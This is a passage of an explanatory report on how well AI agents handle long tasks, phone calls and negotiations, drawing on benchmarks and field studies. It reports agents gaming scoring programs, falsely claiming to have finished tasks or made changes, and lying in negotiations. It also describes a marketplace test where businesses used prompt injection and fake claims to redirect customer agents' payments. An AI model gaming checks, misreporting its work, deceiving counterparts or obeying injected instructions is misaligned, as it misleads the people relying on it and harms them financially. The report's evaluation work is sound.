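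Zhao cites two analyses that find this consistency across METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian report that all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Merlet Echavarría finds that requiring four runs to all succeed shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.4, compared with a factor of four under a constant hazard. So agents are more predictable than their average success rates suggest, which helps a firm that can find out in advance which jobs they fail at.

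### What goes wrong during a long run

These curves don't show what the agent did wrong. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) name three typical failures in *The Horizon Gap*, their survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks. An agent loses track of an earlier decision, drifts away from its goal, or declares a half-finished job done. There is little theory about why such failures happen. Of the 1,419 papers they kept in the first round of their search, only 10 were mainly about why long runs degrade or how to oversee them.

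Memory is the easiest cause to study, because researchers can change the harness without changing the model. When a long run outgrows the context window, the harness has to cut or summarise text before anyone knows which details will matter. Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, prove a limit on what such an agent can recall. If its prompt can hold only a tenth of a long history, it can later reproduce a randomly chosen passage exactly, at best, slightly more than 10% of the time. The limit disappears if the harness stores the full text elsewhere and the agent can retrieve it.

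Xu and colleagues built a harness that shows the model a running list of what is in its prompt, how much room each item takes and how much is left, so it can choose what to move out. They tested it with Gemini 3 Flash on LOCA-Bench, a set of 75 tasks whose records can reach about a million tokens (short pieces of text, often a word each). The agent completed 38 tasks, compared with 17 in a basic harness that keeps adding to the prompt and 32 for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The gain was smaller on a benchmark with shorter records, where the agent scored 58% and the best alternative 52%. Memory clearly matters in very long runs, but the agent still failed at almost half of the LOCA-Bench tasks.

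Some broken plans may be memory failures too. The agent replacing the caterer might decide in the first week to sign with B before giving notice, but a later summary might record only "sign with B, give notice". The agent then can't tell from its prompt that the order matters. If it then gives notice first, it looks the same as an agent that remembered the plan and didn't follow it. Chen and colleagues use "coherence" to mean an agent's ability to keep its actions consistent with one evolving plan, and the remedy depends on why coherence failed. Better storage would fix the summary, but it wouldn't help an agent that ignores what it has stored.

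Early mistakes are most damaging when nothing reveals them. A program with a bug often crashes or fails a test. But if an agent asks caterers for 60 lunches instead of 80, they will quote for 60. The agent could reread its notes, but Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. So an agent might catch half its errors in a coding task and far fewer in a month of calls and emails, even if it makes errors at the same rate in both.

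An agent can also report success when it hasn't done the job, since nothing in its basic cycle checks the work. According to Metavert, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 found that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate, meaning that they satisfied the scoring program without properly doing the task. In most of these runs the agent was presumably gaming the score rather than wrongly believing it had finished, but a client can't rely on the report in either case. An office manager usually has no scoring program, so she would have to ring the caterer and ask whether the contract exists.

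### How much retries, checks and better memory help

All of this describes an agent that works alone and gets one attempt. A firm can run the agent several times, have a second agent check its work, or give it a better memory.

Retries help when failures are random and somebody can recognise a success. In the GPT-5 example, the agent succeeds on 50% of the tasks with one attempt, and at least once in eight attempts on about 67%. If it had a 50% chance at every task, it would succeed at least once in eight attempts on 99.6% of them. A consistent agent is more predictable, but it gains less from retries because it keeps failing at the tasks it can't do.

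Checking could help more. If each step has a 95% chance of success, a checker that catches nine in ten errors and gets them fixed would raise the success rate on a 50-step job from 8% to 78%. One that catches half would raise it only to 28%. A second copy of the same model is probably closer to the weaker checker than one might expect, because whatever misled the first copy may also mislead the second. Access to independent evidence, such as the signed contract or a recording of the call, is likely to help more than another opinion.

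Better memory more than doubled the number of tasks that agents completed in Xu and colleagues' test. But even an agent that remembers its promises exactly can't withdraw them.

Once the office has given notice to its old caterer, a second attempt starts from a worse position than the first. A checker can prevent the mistake by reviewing the letter before the agent sends it, but there is usually no time for that on the phone. Suppose 5 of the 50 steps are things the agent says aloud, which can't be checked or taken back, and the good checker covers the other 45. The success rate then falls from 78% to 62%.

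## Can agents handle phone calls?

The agent in the catering example has to call three businesses to get three quotes, and it can't take back anything it says. Current agents do well on short, routine calls, such as booking a dental check-up. On longer calls with several steps and rules to follow, the best agents still fail about one time in five. In most of the tests, the agent plays the clerk who answers the phone, whereas an agent looking for a caterer would make the call.

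### What a call demands beyond text

An agent can read "$13.50" in a caterer's email, but on the phone it has to tell "thirteen" from "thirty" over kitchen noise. Phone lines also remove the high frequencies that help distinguish an "s" from an "f". Names and email addresses are even harder to get right, because context rarely helps with an unfamiliar spelling.

The agent also has to know when to talk. A two-second silence may mean the caterer has finished speaking, or she may be looking up the price of delivery. "Mm-hmm" usually means "go on" (linguists call this a backchannel), "wait, no" means "stop", and "hold on" may be meant for someone else in the kitchen.

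Finally, the agent has to use its tools while somebody waits. An agent that works in text can spend several minutes checking a calendar and rereading the committee's emails before it answers. On the phone, the caterer will say "hello?" after a few seconds of silence and may hang up.

### Chains and full-duplex models

The older way to build a voice agent is to chain programs together. One turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another reads the reply aloud. This approach works with any language model and leaves a written record at each stage. But every stage adds delay, and if the first program transcribes a price incorrectly, the later programs work from the wrong price.

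Newer models take in sound and produce speech directly, and full-duplex models can also listen while they talk. Earlier systems needed a separate detector to determine when the caller had finished. OpenAI's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live* explains that GPT-Live doesn't need one because its voice model receives the caller's audio continuously. For harder reasoning or tool use, GPT-Live uses another model in the background while the conversation continues. Developers have been able to build phone agents with GPT-Live since September 2026, when OpenAI published *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*.

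Splitting the work this way can fail at the handover. Some developers found that GPT-Live-1 sometimes confirmed a request aloud without passing it to the model that was supposed to carry it out, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio*. If this happened on a call, caterer B would hear "I'll email you the headcount now" and never get the email. OpenAI says the version it released in November is better at completing tasks and recognising letters and numbers, but it published no test results.

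### 278 calls to customer service

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of whole calls. Most of the researchers work at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. They had voice agents do 278 tasks by phone (114 in retail, 114 in telecoms and 50 for an airline). The tasks come from an existing text benchmark, so the voice and text scores are directly comparable. A customer might want to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address in the same call. The agent has to follow the company's policies and make the right changes in its database. A program compares the database with the correct final state, and a language model checks whether the agent told the customer what it should have.

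The callers are simulated. GPT-4.1 writes their lines, including "um"s and short answers, and a speech program reads them in one of several voices. In the clean condition, callers have American accents, never interrupt, and call from somewhere quiet. In the realistic condition, they have varied accents, traffic or chatter in the background, and gaps in the connection. They also cough, talk to other people in the room, and interrupt. Every two seconds, a language model decides whether the caller should cut in or say "mm-hmm".

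| Model | Clean | Realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini Live 2.5 | 31% | 26% |
| OpenAI, GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 49% | 35% |
| xAI, Grok Voice Agent | 51% | 38% |

GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in text, so most of the gap between text and voice appears even without noise or accents. But GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers. GPT-4.1, which doesn't, scored 54% in text, only three points more than the best voice model on a clean line. This suggests that a lack of time to think lowered the voice agents' scores more than speech itself did.

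Accents lowered scores the most on average, but the effect depended on the model. In the retail tasks, adding accents alone lowered xAI's score from 48% to 30% and OpenAI's from 71% to 60%, while Google's fell by one point. The accents were synthetic, so these figures are only a rough guide to how the models would perform with real speakers. Even so, an agent that understands one caterer much better than another could easily choose the wrong one.

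None of the three models managed the conversation well. xAI's model interrupted callers 84 times per 100 turns. OpenAI's interrupted only 14 times per 100 turns, but it ignored just 6% of the coughs, "mm-hmm"s and remarks to other people. Google's often failed to answer, or to stop talking when the caller cut in.

Two people reviewed 91 failed calls on tasks that models had mostly completed under easier conditions. They blamed the simulated caller for 14 and the agent for 77. Of those 77, the agent made a reasoning error in 29, misheard something in 26, and made something up in 12. One agent told a caller "I've updated your shipping address" without having called any tool.

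Checking the caller's identity was the biggest obstacle. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out letter by letter, and they couldn't do anything else until the check succeeded. An agent calling a caterer wouldn't usually have to verify who answered, but it would need an email address for the contract.

Reasoning probably matters more as a call goes on. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) asked people to compare pairs of spoken replies during their own conversations with voice models. Early in a conversation, replies lost mostly because the model had misheard. From the eleventh turn on, the content was more often the problem.

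### How fast the scores have risen

Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, a later account of the benchmark, reports that the best score rose from 30% for a model from August 2025 to 67% for an xAI model from April 2026 that reasons before it speaks. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran the benchmark on what appears to be the same xAI model and got 52%. That 15-point difference is a good reason not to read much into small gaps between models.

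Scores have kept rising since then. The table below shows scores from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* in mid-November 2026. They appear to come from the original version of τ-voice. The company also runs a second version with a different simulated caller, and the two versions' scores aren't comparable.

| System | τ-voice | Success with human callers |
|---|---|---|
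| Phonic 1 | 79.9% | 92.3% |
| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra | 74.5% (one run) | 87.4% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live, extended thinking | 68.6% | 89.1% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 38.8% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% | 93.2% |

GPT-Realtime-1.5 is a useful check because its 38.8% is close to the 35% that Ray and colleagues measured in March. The best τ-voice score has roughly doubled since their paper. Thinking time again seems to explain much of the gain. Extended thinking more than doubles Gemini 3.8 Live's score, and in a separate test it raises the model's average wait before speaking only from 1.18 to 1.35 seconds.

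The last column comes from a test with real people, described in Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. Each participant gets a scenario, such as booking a check-up for Tuesday at 9:30 or ordering two pizzas and a side for under $45, and carries it out with two unidentified systems. A call counts as a success if the agent makes the right final tool call, such as the correct booking. The score excludes calls in which the participant abandoned or changed the task.

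Human callers didn't make the calls especially hard for the agents. Gemini 3.8 Live without extended thinking fails 70% of the τ-voice tasks but only 7% of these calls, presumably because booking a check-up involves fewer steps and rules than sorting out a phone contract. The best score was already 94.7% in August (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so this test can measure little further progress.

Chains are still competitive on simple calls. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* gives ElevenLabs' standard chain a success rate of 90.5%, higher than that of several models that process speech directly.

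Errors still compound over a job that takes many calls. An agent with an 80% chance of handling each call properly has only about a one-in-three chance of getting through five calls without a failure.

### Speech from real people

The simulated callers in τ-voice are more patient than real ones and never forget what they wanted. A language model also generates their hesitations. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead used 100 recordings of 12 people, including some non-native speakers with Korean or Russian backgrounds. The speakers asked for things like flights, currency conversions and apartment searches in their own words, mostly using built-in microphones. The recordings contain fillers, pauses, false starts and changes of mind. To pass, an agent had to call exactly the right tools with every detail correct.

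| System | Passed | Passed when speakers corrected themselves | Seconds until the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 60% | 59% | 6.9 |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 35% | 4.3 |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 47% | 7.3 |
| Chain (Whisper, GPT-4o, speech synthesis) | 45% | 18% | 10.1 |
| Grok | 43% | 29% | 6.7 |
| Ultravox v0.7 | 41% | 35% | 8.4 |

Self-corrections are sentences like "a flight to New York, actually, wait, make that Boston". A caterer might similarly say "thirteen fifty, no, sorry, that's without delivery". The chain did worst on self-corrections, but the benchmark has only about twenty such recordings, so a few more or fewer successes would change the ranking.

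The delays are long for a conversation, and a booking system or calendar would add to them, because the tools in this test responded instantly. Some agents fill the silence with phrases like "let me check on that". Ultravox did so in 88% of its responses, and in 48% it started speaking before the user had finished. Gemini Live 3.1 was the fastest, but it didn't respond to 22 of the 100 recordings.

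The agents were answering recordings, so they couldn't ask "did you say Boston?" and get a reply. In a real call, a good agent would read the details back and catch some of these errors. These systems are also a generation or more behind the leaders in the November table.

### Agents that place calls

Telephone agents for consumers are older than ChatGPT. In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, which called a hair salon and a restaurant, said "mm-hmm" at the right moments, and didn't tell the people who answered that they were talking to a machine. After criticism, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. The user chose a business, a time and the number of people, and Duplex made the booking within those limits.

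Chen and Metz reported in the *New York Times* in 2019 that, according to Google, a human at a call centre started about 25% of the calls and a human stepped in during about 15% of the rest. About 64% of the calls therefore ran without a person on Google's side (0.75 × 0.85), though a fully automated call could still fail to get a table.

In July 2025 Google introduced a different kind of call for Search users across the United States. Someone looking for a pet groomer answers a few questions about the animal and the service, and Google's AI calls local businesses to ask about prices and availability. The user gets a summary and decides what to do. Google's announcement included no success rate. The agent collects information without committing the user to anything, so the worst likely outcome is a wrong price. For the caterer, such an agent would handle the first round of quotes but not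 the call in which B agrees to $14.75.

τ-Entity, a newer test run by Artificial Analysis, is closer to this kind of work. The agent places a call to collect one missing detail, such as a name, date or email address. It passes each of the 200 tasks only if it gets the detail right on a normal line, on a very noisy one, and with heavily distorted speech. The score is therefore a kind of pass^3, which is stricter than an average success rate.

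### Experiments with people on the line

Two field experiments also measured what happened after the call. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made all the hiring decisions. AI interviews raised the share of applicants who got an offer by 12%, the share who started work by 18%, and the share still employed after 30 days by 17%. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% picked the AI.

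The agent seems to have been good at getting applicants to talk, since its interviews produced more information relevant to hiring. But both sides of an interview want the conversation to succeed, and most of the questions are known in advance.

In debt collection, AI callers recovered substantially less than human callers, according to *How Good Is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which studied calls to borrowers who had missed a payment. The study combined a randomised experiment with a comparison of borrowers just above and below a cutoff that determined who called them. When humans took over the calls after six days, much of the gap closed, but a year later the borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original missed payment. They were also more likely to miss later payments. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound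 by a promise they make to a machine.

The AI callers in that study are older than the systems in the November table, so better models may have narrowed the gap. But if the explanation is right, a more fluent voice won't close it completely. Caterer B might quote a price to an agent as readily as to an office manager, then feel freer to raise it. Bargaining once an agent has the other side's attention is a separate skill.

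### Who answers, and what they must be told

An agent can't get a price from a caterer who hangs up on it. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, about 5% of the applicants interviewed by the AI ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to it. Those applicants wanted a job, so a busy caterer with nothing to gain from a price enquiry would probably hang up more often.

People might hang up less often if an agent didn't say it was an AI, but the law limits this. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design systems that talk to people so that they disclose being an AI by the start of the conversation, unless it is obvious. American federal rules focus more on consent. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on telephone calls. Callers who use such voices generally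 need prior consent to ring a mobile phone, and they must say at the start which business is responsible for the call. Later in 2024 the commission proposed a separate rule on disclosing the use of AI. An office whose agent rings small caterers on their mobiles to ask for quotes might therefore need their consent first.

At larger companies, another AI agent may answer the call. The American insurer Guardian Life plans to have Sierra's agents take about a million calls a year about dental benefits, according to *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents* (Dina, 2026). SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, claims that its voice agent takes 20,000 calls a day for the satellite internet service Starlink and resolves about 70% of them without a person, according to IT之家's *SpaceXAI 发布 Grok Voice 3.0*. A call can end without a person stepping in and still leave the customer's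 problem unsolved, so the 70% figure isn't comparable with a test score. Starlink's example does show that some firms already let agents speak for them on a large scale, in calls where the firm sets the rules and can transfer the caller to a person.

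## How well do agents negotiate in controlled tests?

Nobody outside caterer B can tell whether $14.75 was a good price. In controlled tests, the testers set both sides' limits, so they can judge how good each deal is. The best agents close almost every possible deal, rarely accept one that loses money, and bargain about as well as business students who have taken a negotiation course. The agents still get noticeably less than the best strategy would. The tests are short, and most involve only a single price.

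### How testers score a bargain

Suppose a seller would take as little as $60 for a used desk, and a buyer would pay as much as $100. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices each would accept. The $40 gap between them is the surplus. If they agree on $70, the buyer gains $30 and the seller gains $10, so the buyer's share of the surplus is 75%. If the buyer would pay at most $50, there is no surplus, and any deal leaves at least one of them worse off than no deal.

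The deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement, is easy to measure, but an agent can get a high one by giving in. An agent that pays $99 for every such desk has a deal rate of 100% and gains $1 each time. An agent that holds out for $70 and loses one desk in five has a deal rate of 80% and gains an average of $24 per negotiation (0.8 × $30). If failed negotiations count as zero, the first agent gets 2.5% of the surplus and the second gets 60%.

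### Agents against business students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapts cases from MBA negotiation courses. Two sides exchange messages for up to six rounds. Each has private instructions that determine how much every possible deal is worth to it, and what it gets if there is no deal. Some cases are only about a price, such as the sale of a small property. Others are about a job offer, where salary, start date, location and holidays are all negotiable. In the job cases, the two sides can increase the total value of the deal by trading one term for another. For example, a recruiter who badly needs somebody by June can offer more holiday in return for an early start.

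Students bargained with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. In a property case, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the surplus over 68 sessions. In a job-offer case, it took 46.2% over 40 sessions, but the difference from an even split could easily be chance. The students had just been coached in that kind of negotiation, and a special harness helped GPT-5.

GPT-5 seems roughly as good as a trained student, but the property experiment doesn't establish that it is better. GPT-5 was always the buyer, and one role can be easier than the other. In a different price case, Zhu and colleagues estimate that two equally skilled models would split the surplus about 62 to 38 because of their roles alone. An advantage that large would be enough to explain GPT-5's result. The students also came from one school and weren't bargaining with their own money.

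In another job-offer case, pairs of students together created 87% of the maximum surplus on average. Pairs of GPT-5 agents created 96%, but pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents created only 80%.

The special harness closed much of this gap. It makes the model track what the other side seems to want and set a goal and tactics for each round. With it, Opus 4.5 rose to 90% and Grok 3 from 85% to 96%, while GPT-5 barely changed. No model in the special harness did significantly worse than the students. Part of what looks like poor negotiating is therefore easy to fix, but the extra text made Claude Sonnet 4.5 worse at calculating payoffs in cases with several issues, where the share it got right fell from 80% to 57%.

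To rank 13 models, Zhu and colleagues had them bargain with each other in three cases and fitted this formula to the results:

expected share of A = σ(θ_A − θ_B + adjustments)

Here θ is a model's skill, and σ is the same function as in METR's time-horizon curve. The adjustments account for who speaks first and which role each model has. In the standard harness, GPT-5 came first with a skill of 0.22, and ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, came last with −0.36. Other things being equal, GPT-5 should therefore get about 64% of the surplus against ERNIE 4.5, but only about 52% against Grok 4.1 Fast, which came second with 0.13.

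The ranking depends heavily on the type of case. Claude Opus 4.5 came first in the cases with several issues and eleventh in the one about price. A firm that picks its purchasing agent by an overall score could easily pick the wrong one for the type of negotiation it needs.

### A counterpart with known rules

When two language models bargain, a good result may only mean that the other one was weak. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, avoid this with TERMS-Bench, a test in which the counterpart is a program whose rules the testers know. Each counterpart has a hidden reservation price, a degree of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). A seller's next asking price is roughly

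*p*_new = *p*_old − λ(*p*_old − *r*)

where *r* is its reservation price and λ is the fraction of the remaining gap that it gives up. Urgent and conciliatory counterparts have a higher λ, and aggressive ones a lower one. If a seller with a reservation price of $60 asks $90 and λ is 0.2, it next asks $84 and then $79.20. The program also adds some random noise and reacts to the agent's own concessions. A language model puts each decision into words, but it can't change the decision.

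All agents face the same 1,800 situations, and the testers can calculate a near-optimal strategy for comparison. In a third of the situations, no good deal exists. The table shows some results for the rest, with failed negotiations scored as zero.

| Agent | Deal rate | Share of surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53% |
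| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% |
| Fixed rule | 99.9% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% |

The fixed rule gives up 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with every offer, whatever the other side does. It closes as many deals as any language model. Doubao closes deals slightly more often than Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 gets a third more of the surplus. That is still only 76% of what the near-optimal strategy would get.

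The testers know what the counterpart is hiding, so they can look for the causes. One is that agents respond badly to tone. Some counterparts write messages that reflect their real stance, while others follow similar pricing rules but reveal little. All 13 models got less of the surplus when the messages reflected the counterpart's stance, by between one and six percentage points, even though such hints should help an agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents concede too much to a friendly counterpart and handle pressure poorly. The effect shrank when the researchers used real product prices from Amazon, probably because a public price gives the agent a more reliable reference. The caterer agent has a similar reference in its other two quotes.

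Agents also learn little about the other side during a negotiation. When leading models had to estimate the counterpart's hidden traits in each of ten rounds, their estimates either stayed just as inaccurate or got worse.

To measure how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues gave agents the correct probabilities for those traits in one condition and the traits themselves in another. For Opus 4.6, the probabilities closed 18% of the gap to the near-optimal strategy, and the traits closed another 53%. The remaining 29% came from failing to use the information it had. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, hardly improved even when it was given the traits, because its problem was choosing a good offer.

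These differences add up over many deals. In a version where the agent is a merchant with costs and resale prices, Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 over 192 situations, compared with $48,776 for the best fixed rule. It still missed 29% of the available profit.

### Two comparisons with economic theory

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that when both sides' limits are private, no voluntary and self-financing set of rules can guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens. So an agent that misses some good deals isn't necessarily making a mistake, because holding out for better terms may mean losing some of them.

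*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations in which five models from 2025 bargained over 600 products in every combination of buyer and seller. The agents made formal offers through a tool and chatted separately, so a program could tell an actual offer of $80 from a remark about what similar desks cost.

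The most successful model got both the largest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. As a seller, it opened far above its cost and then came down over several rounds. One theoretical explanation is that lowering the price gradually lets a seller find out how much each buyer will pay, and so charge a keen buyer $95 and a reluctant one $70. A buyer who makes quick concessions reveals a high limit, which makes this easier. The most accommodating buyers in the tournament predictably got the smallest share, but they also closed the fewest deals.

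The agents' instructions already recommended ambitious opening offers and slow concessions, so the tournament mostly tested how well models follow good advice. It doesn't show that they would find the strategy on their own.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, used a harder supply-chain problem. A buyer and a seller negotiate both a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knows how strong demand will be. They compared the agents with a Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy, given what it believes, and both update their beliefs correctly from the offers they see. For example, a buyer who turns down a large order at a fair price may reveal that demand is weak.

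Across 9,840 negotiations between agents, nine models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, not counting any loss from delay. They took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. When each round of delay reduces the value of a deal, the extra rounds eliminate between 21% and 34% of the surplus. That reduction is an assumption of the test. Two programs can exchange three offers in a minute, so most firms would lose far less. They would lose more if each round had to wait for a person, as it did when the one employee who sets B's prices was away until Thursday.

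The buyer's share of the surplus depended on which company made the model. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 40% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's best model kept only 27% of the surplus when selling to other companies' best models. This casts some doubt on the idea that a more capable agent reliably gets the better price, which Anthropic's Project Deal experiment seemed to support.

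The agents' instructions mattered more than the model. The experiment told the agents how patient each side was, and those settings accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's design could explain. A firm can easily tell its agent to be patient, but in this test both agents knew the settings. A real supplier has no reason to believe a buyer that claims it can wait.

### How often agents accept a deal worse than none

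An agent that gets only a small share of the surplus still leaves its principal better off, but one that pays above the principal's limit leaves the principal worse off than if there had been no deal. How often agents overpay in this way varies widely across the four sets of tests.

| Test | Models | Losing deals |
|---|---|---|
| Bergemann and colleagues, a good deal exists | five from 2025 | under 1% |
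| Bergemann and colleagues, no good deal exists | the same five | buyers up to 0.4%, sellers up to 2.3% |
| TERMS-Bench, no good deal exists | 13, mostly from 2026 | one case in 600 for one model, none for the others |
| PieArena | 13, mostly from 2025 | 0% to 5%, depending on the model |
| Liang and Xu | three weakest of nine | 19.2% |
| Liang and Xu | three mid-tier | 0.6% |
| Liang and Xu | three strongest | 0.0% |

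Some of the low figures are partly due to how the tests were designed. Bergemann and colleagues instructed their agents to calculate the gain from a deal before accepting it. Zhu and colleagues excluded any model that failed to walk away from an impossible deal. Liang and Xu deliberately left out such safeguards.

Agents probably also find it easier to stay within a limit when they can compare an offer with a single number than when they have to weigh several factors. In the supply-chain test, whether a contract loses money depends on the quantity, the payment and the likely demand. GPT-4o-mini never broke its price limit in the simpler version of TERMS-Bench, but about a third of the deals it closed lost money in the merchant version, where profit depends on several costs. Caterer A's "$13.50 plus delivery" also requires a calculation, because the agent has to work out the delivery cost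 per head before it can compare the quote with $15.

A firm can guard against most of these errors with a program that recalculates the profit on each contract and blocks any that would lose money. This works when an agent submits offers in writing, but less well when it negotiates by phone.

### Language models against purpose-built negotiators

Computer programs negotiated long before language models existed. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., November 2026) compared language models with programs that don't use them in a simulated freight market, where shippers and carriers bargain over the price of moving goods. Nine language models each played both roles against fixed opponents. They did significantly worse than the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none.

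One of those programs fits a line to the other side's past offers, uses it to predict what the other side will accept, and then chooses its own offer by expected value:

value of an offer = *P* × gain if accepted + (1 − *P*) × value of continuing

*P* is the estimated chance that the other side accepts. Suppose the desk buyer with a $100 limit thinks continuing to bargain is worth $10. If an offer of $70 has a 50% chance of success, it is worth $20 (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10). If an offer of $80 has a 90% chance, it is worth $19 (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10), so $70 is slightly better. The other strong program learned to imitate this one.

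The result is weak evidence about the best current agents. The language models had between 1 and 72 billion parameters, small compared with leading models, and none was newer than early 2025. They ran on a single workstation with a 90-second limit per reply. One of the largest, a version of DeepSeek-R1, exceeded the limit so often that it found a trading partner on only one simulated day in 40. Another, Llama 3.3 70B, earned the highest average profit of any shipper, though its lead could be due to chance. The researchers also work for a company that develops automated freight negotiation.

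A firm could also combine the two by having a language model do the talking and call a pricing program as a tool. That would probably help weak models most, since GPT-4o-mini chose poor offers in TERMS-Bench even when it knew the other side's hidden traits. The stronger models lost more from not knowing those traits. A pricing program would also help less when the deal depends on things that are hard to price, such as whether the committee liked the food.

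### First offers and manipulation

In most of these tests, the agent deals with one counterpart that does nothing worse than bargain hard. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) instead simulates a market in which customers' agents choose between businesses' agents when looking for restaurants and home repairs. All the models Microsoft tested strongly tended to take the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer.

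Microsoft also had some businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents with fake credentials, false claims of popularity or prompt injection (text written to look like instructions the agent must follow). Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of it. GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the manipulative businesses when those businesses used prompt injection.

Sonnet 4 is a year newer than GPT-4o, which suggests progress, but the two also come from different companies. The tests from 2026 don't settle the matter, because none of them includes prompt injection or measures whether an agent takes the first of several offers. In TERMS-Bench, most agents, including recent ones, got their worst results against counterparts who apply pressure. So newer models may be much harder to hijack through prompt injection but still give in easily to pressure.

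Newer models aren't always better bargainers. In TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini captured 19% of the surplus, GPT-5.4 captured 53% and GPT-5.5 captured 61%. But Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than Opus 4.6, and in *PieArena* GPT-5.2 ranked below the older GPT-5. Both declines are larger than the margins of error. Scores in these tests haven't doubled steadily as METR's time horizons have, and they couldn't do so for long because a share of the surplus can't exceed 100%.

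### What short tests leave out

In these tests, an agreed price is final, but Caterer B agreed to $14.75 on the phone and then asked for $15.60 just before the deadline. An agent might do very well in *PieArena* and still not know how to respond to that. Agents in these tests also know exactly what each outcome is worth, whereas the office manager's $15 was a guess that she might revise.

Most test negotiations are also one-off, which rewards behaviour that would backfire in a long relationship. B, for example, will deliver lunch every working day for a year. If it discovers that the agent invented a rival quote, or simply feels squeezed, it can use cheaper ingredients. Zhu and colleagues had language models judge how often each agent in their tests lied, and the rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 11% for Grok 4. Agents that lied more than their counterparts tended to get a slightly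 larger share of the surplus, and those with a better reputation tended to get a slightly smaller one. These are only correlations, and a judge model can mistake ordinary bluffing for a lie.

One version of TERMS-Bench links several deals through a cash balance that carries over from one to the next. Five of the seven models tested never went bankrupt, while GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half of its runs. This setup shows how small errors accumulate, but it doesn't test trust, because the counterparts follow fixed rules.

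The tests also leave out most of the people involved in a real project. *PieArena* covers deals with several issues, but only between two parties. The lunch job has three caterers, six committee members and a finance department, and the agent's own side may disagree about what it wants. Competitors can affect the outcome as much as the counterpart does. In the freight market, one learned program (not a language model) had trained in negotiations without competitors. As a carrier, it found a partner 62% of the time in a balanced market, but only 16% of the time when shippers were scarce, because other carriers offered shippers better prices.

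Finally, when two language models bargain in a test, each can respond to the other's offers, but neither learns from earlier negotiations. Zhang and colleagues found that each model has a recognisable bargaining style that changes little with the counterpart. A caterer that often sells to offices using the same model could work out how much it usually concedes and how soon. The agent's results would then get worse over time, even though its test score stayed the same.

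## What happens when agents bargain for real people?

In most of the tests above, the deals had no real consequences. Agents have also bargained over people's belongings and companies' money. They closed many acceptable deals without supervision, and a stronger model got better prices. It is less clear how well they do against professional suppliers, because many of the published figures come from companies that sell the agents.

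### A market for second-hand goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which Claude did all the bargaining for 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. Each participant had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel, and they couldn't ask the participants questions or get their approval along the way.

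Anthropic ran four such markets in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one market counted, an all-Opus one, and participants didn't know which it was until the end. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items, and people then exchanged the goods in person.

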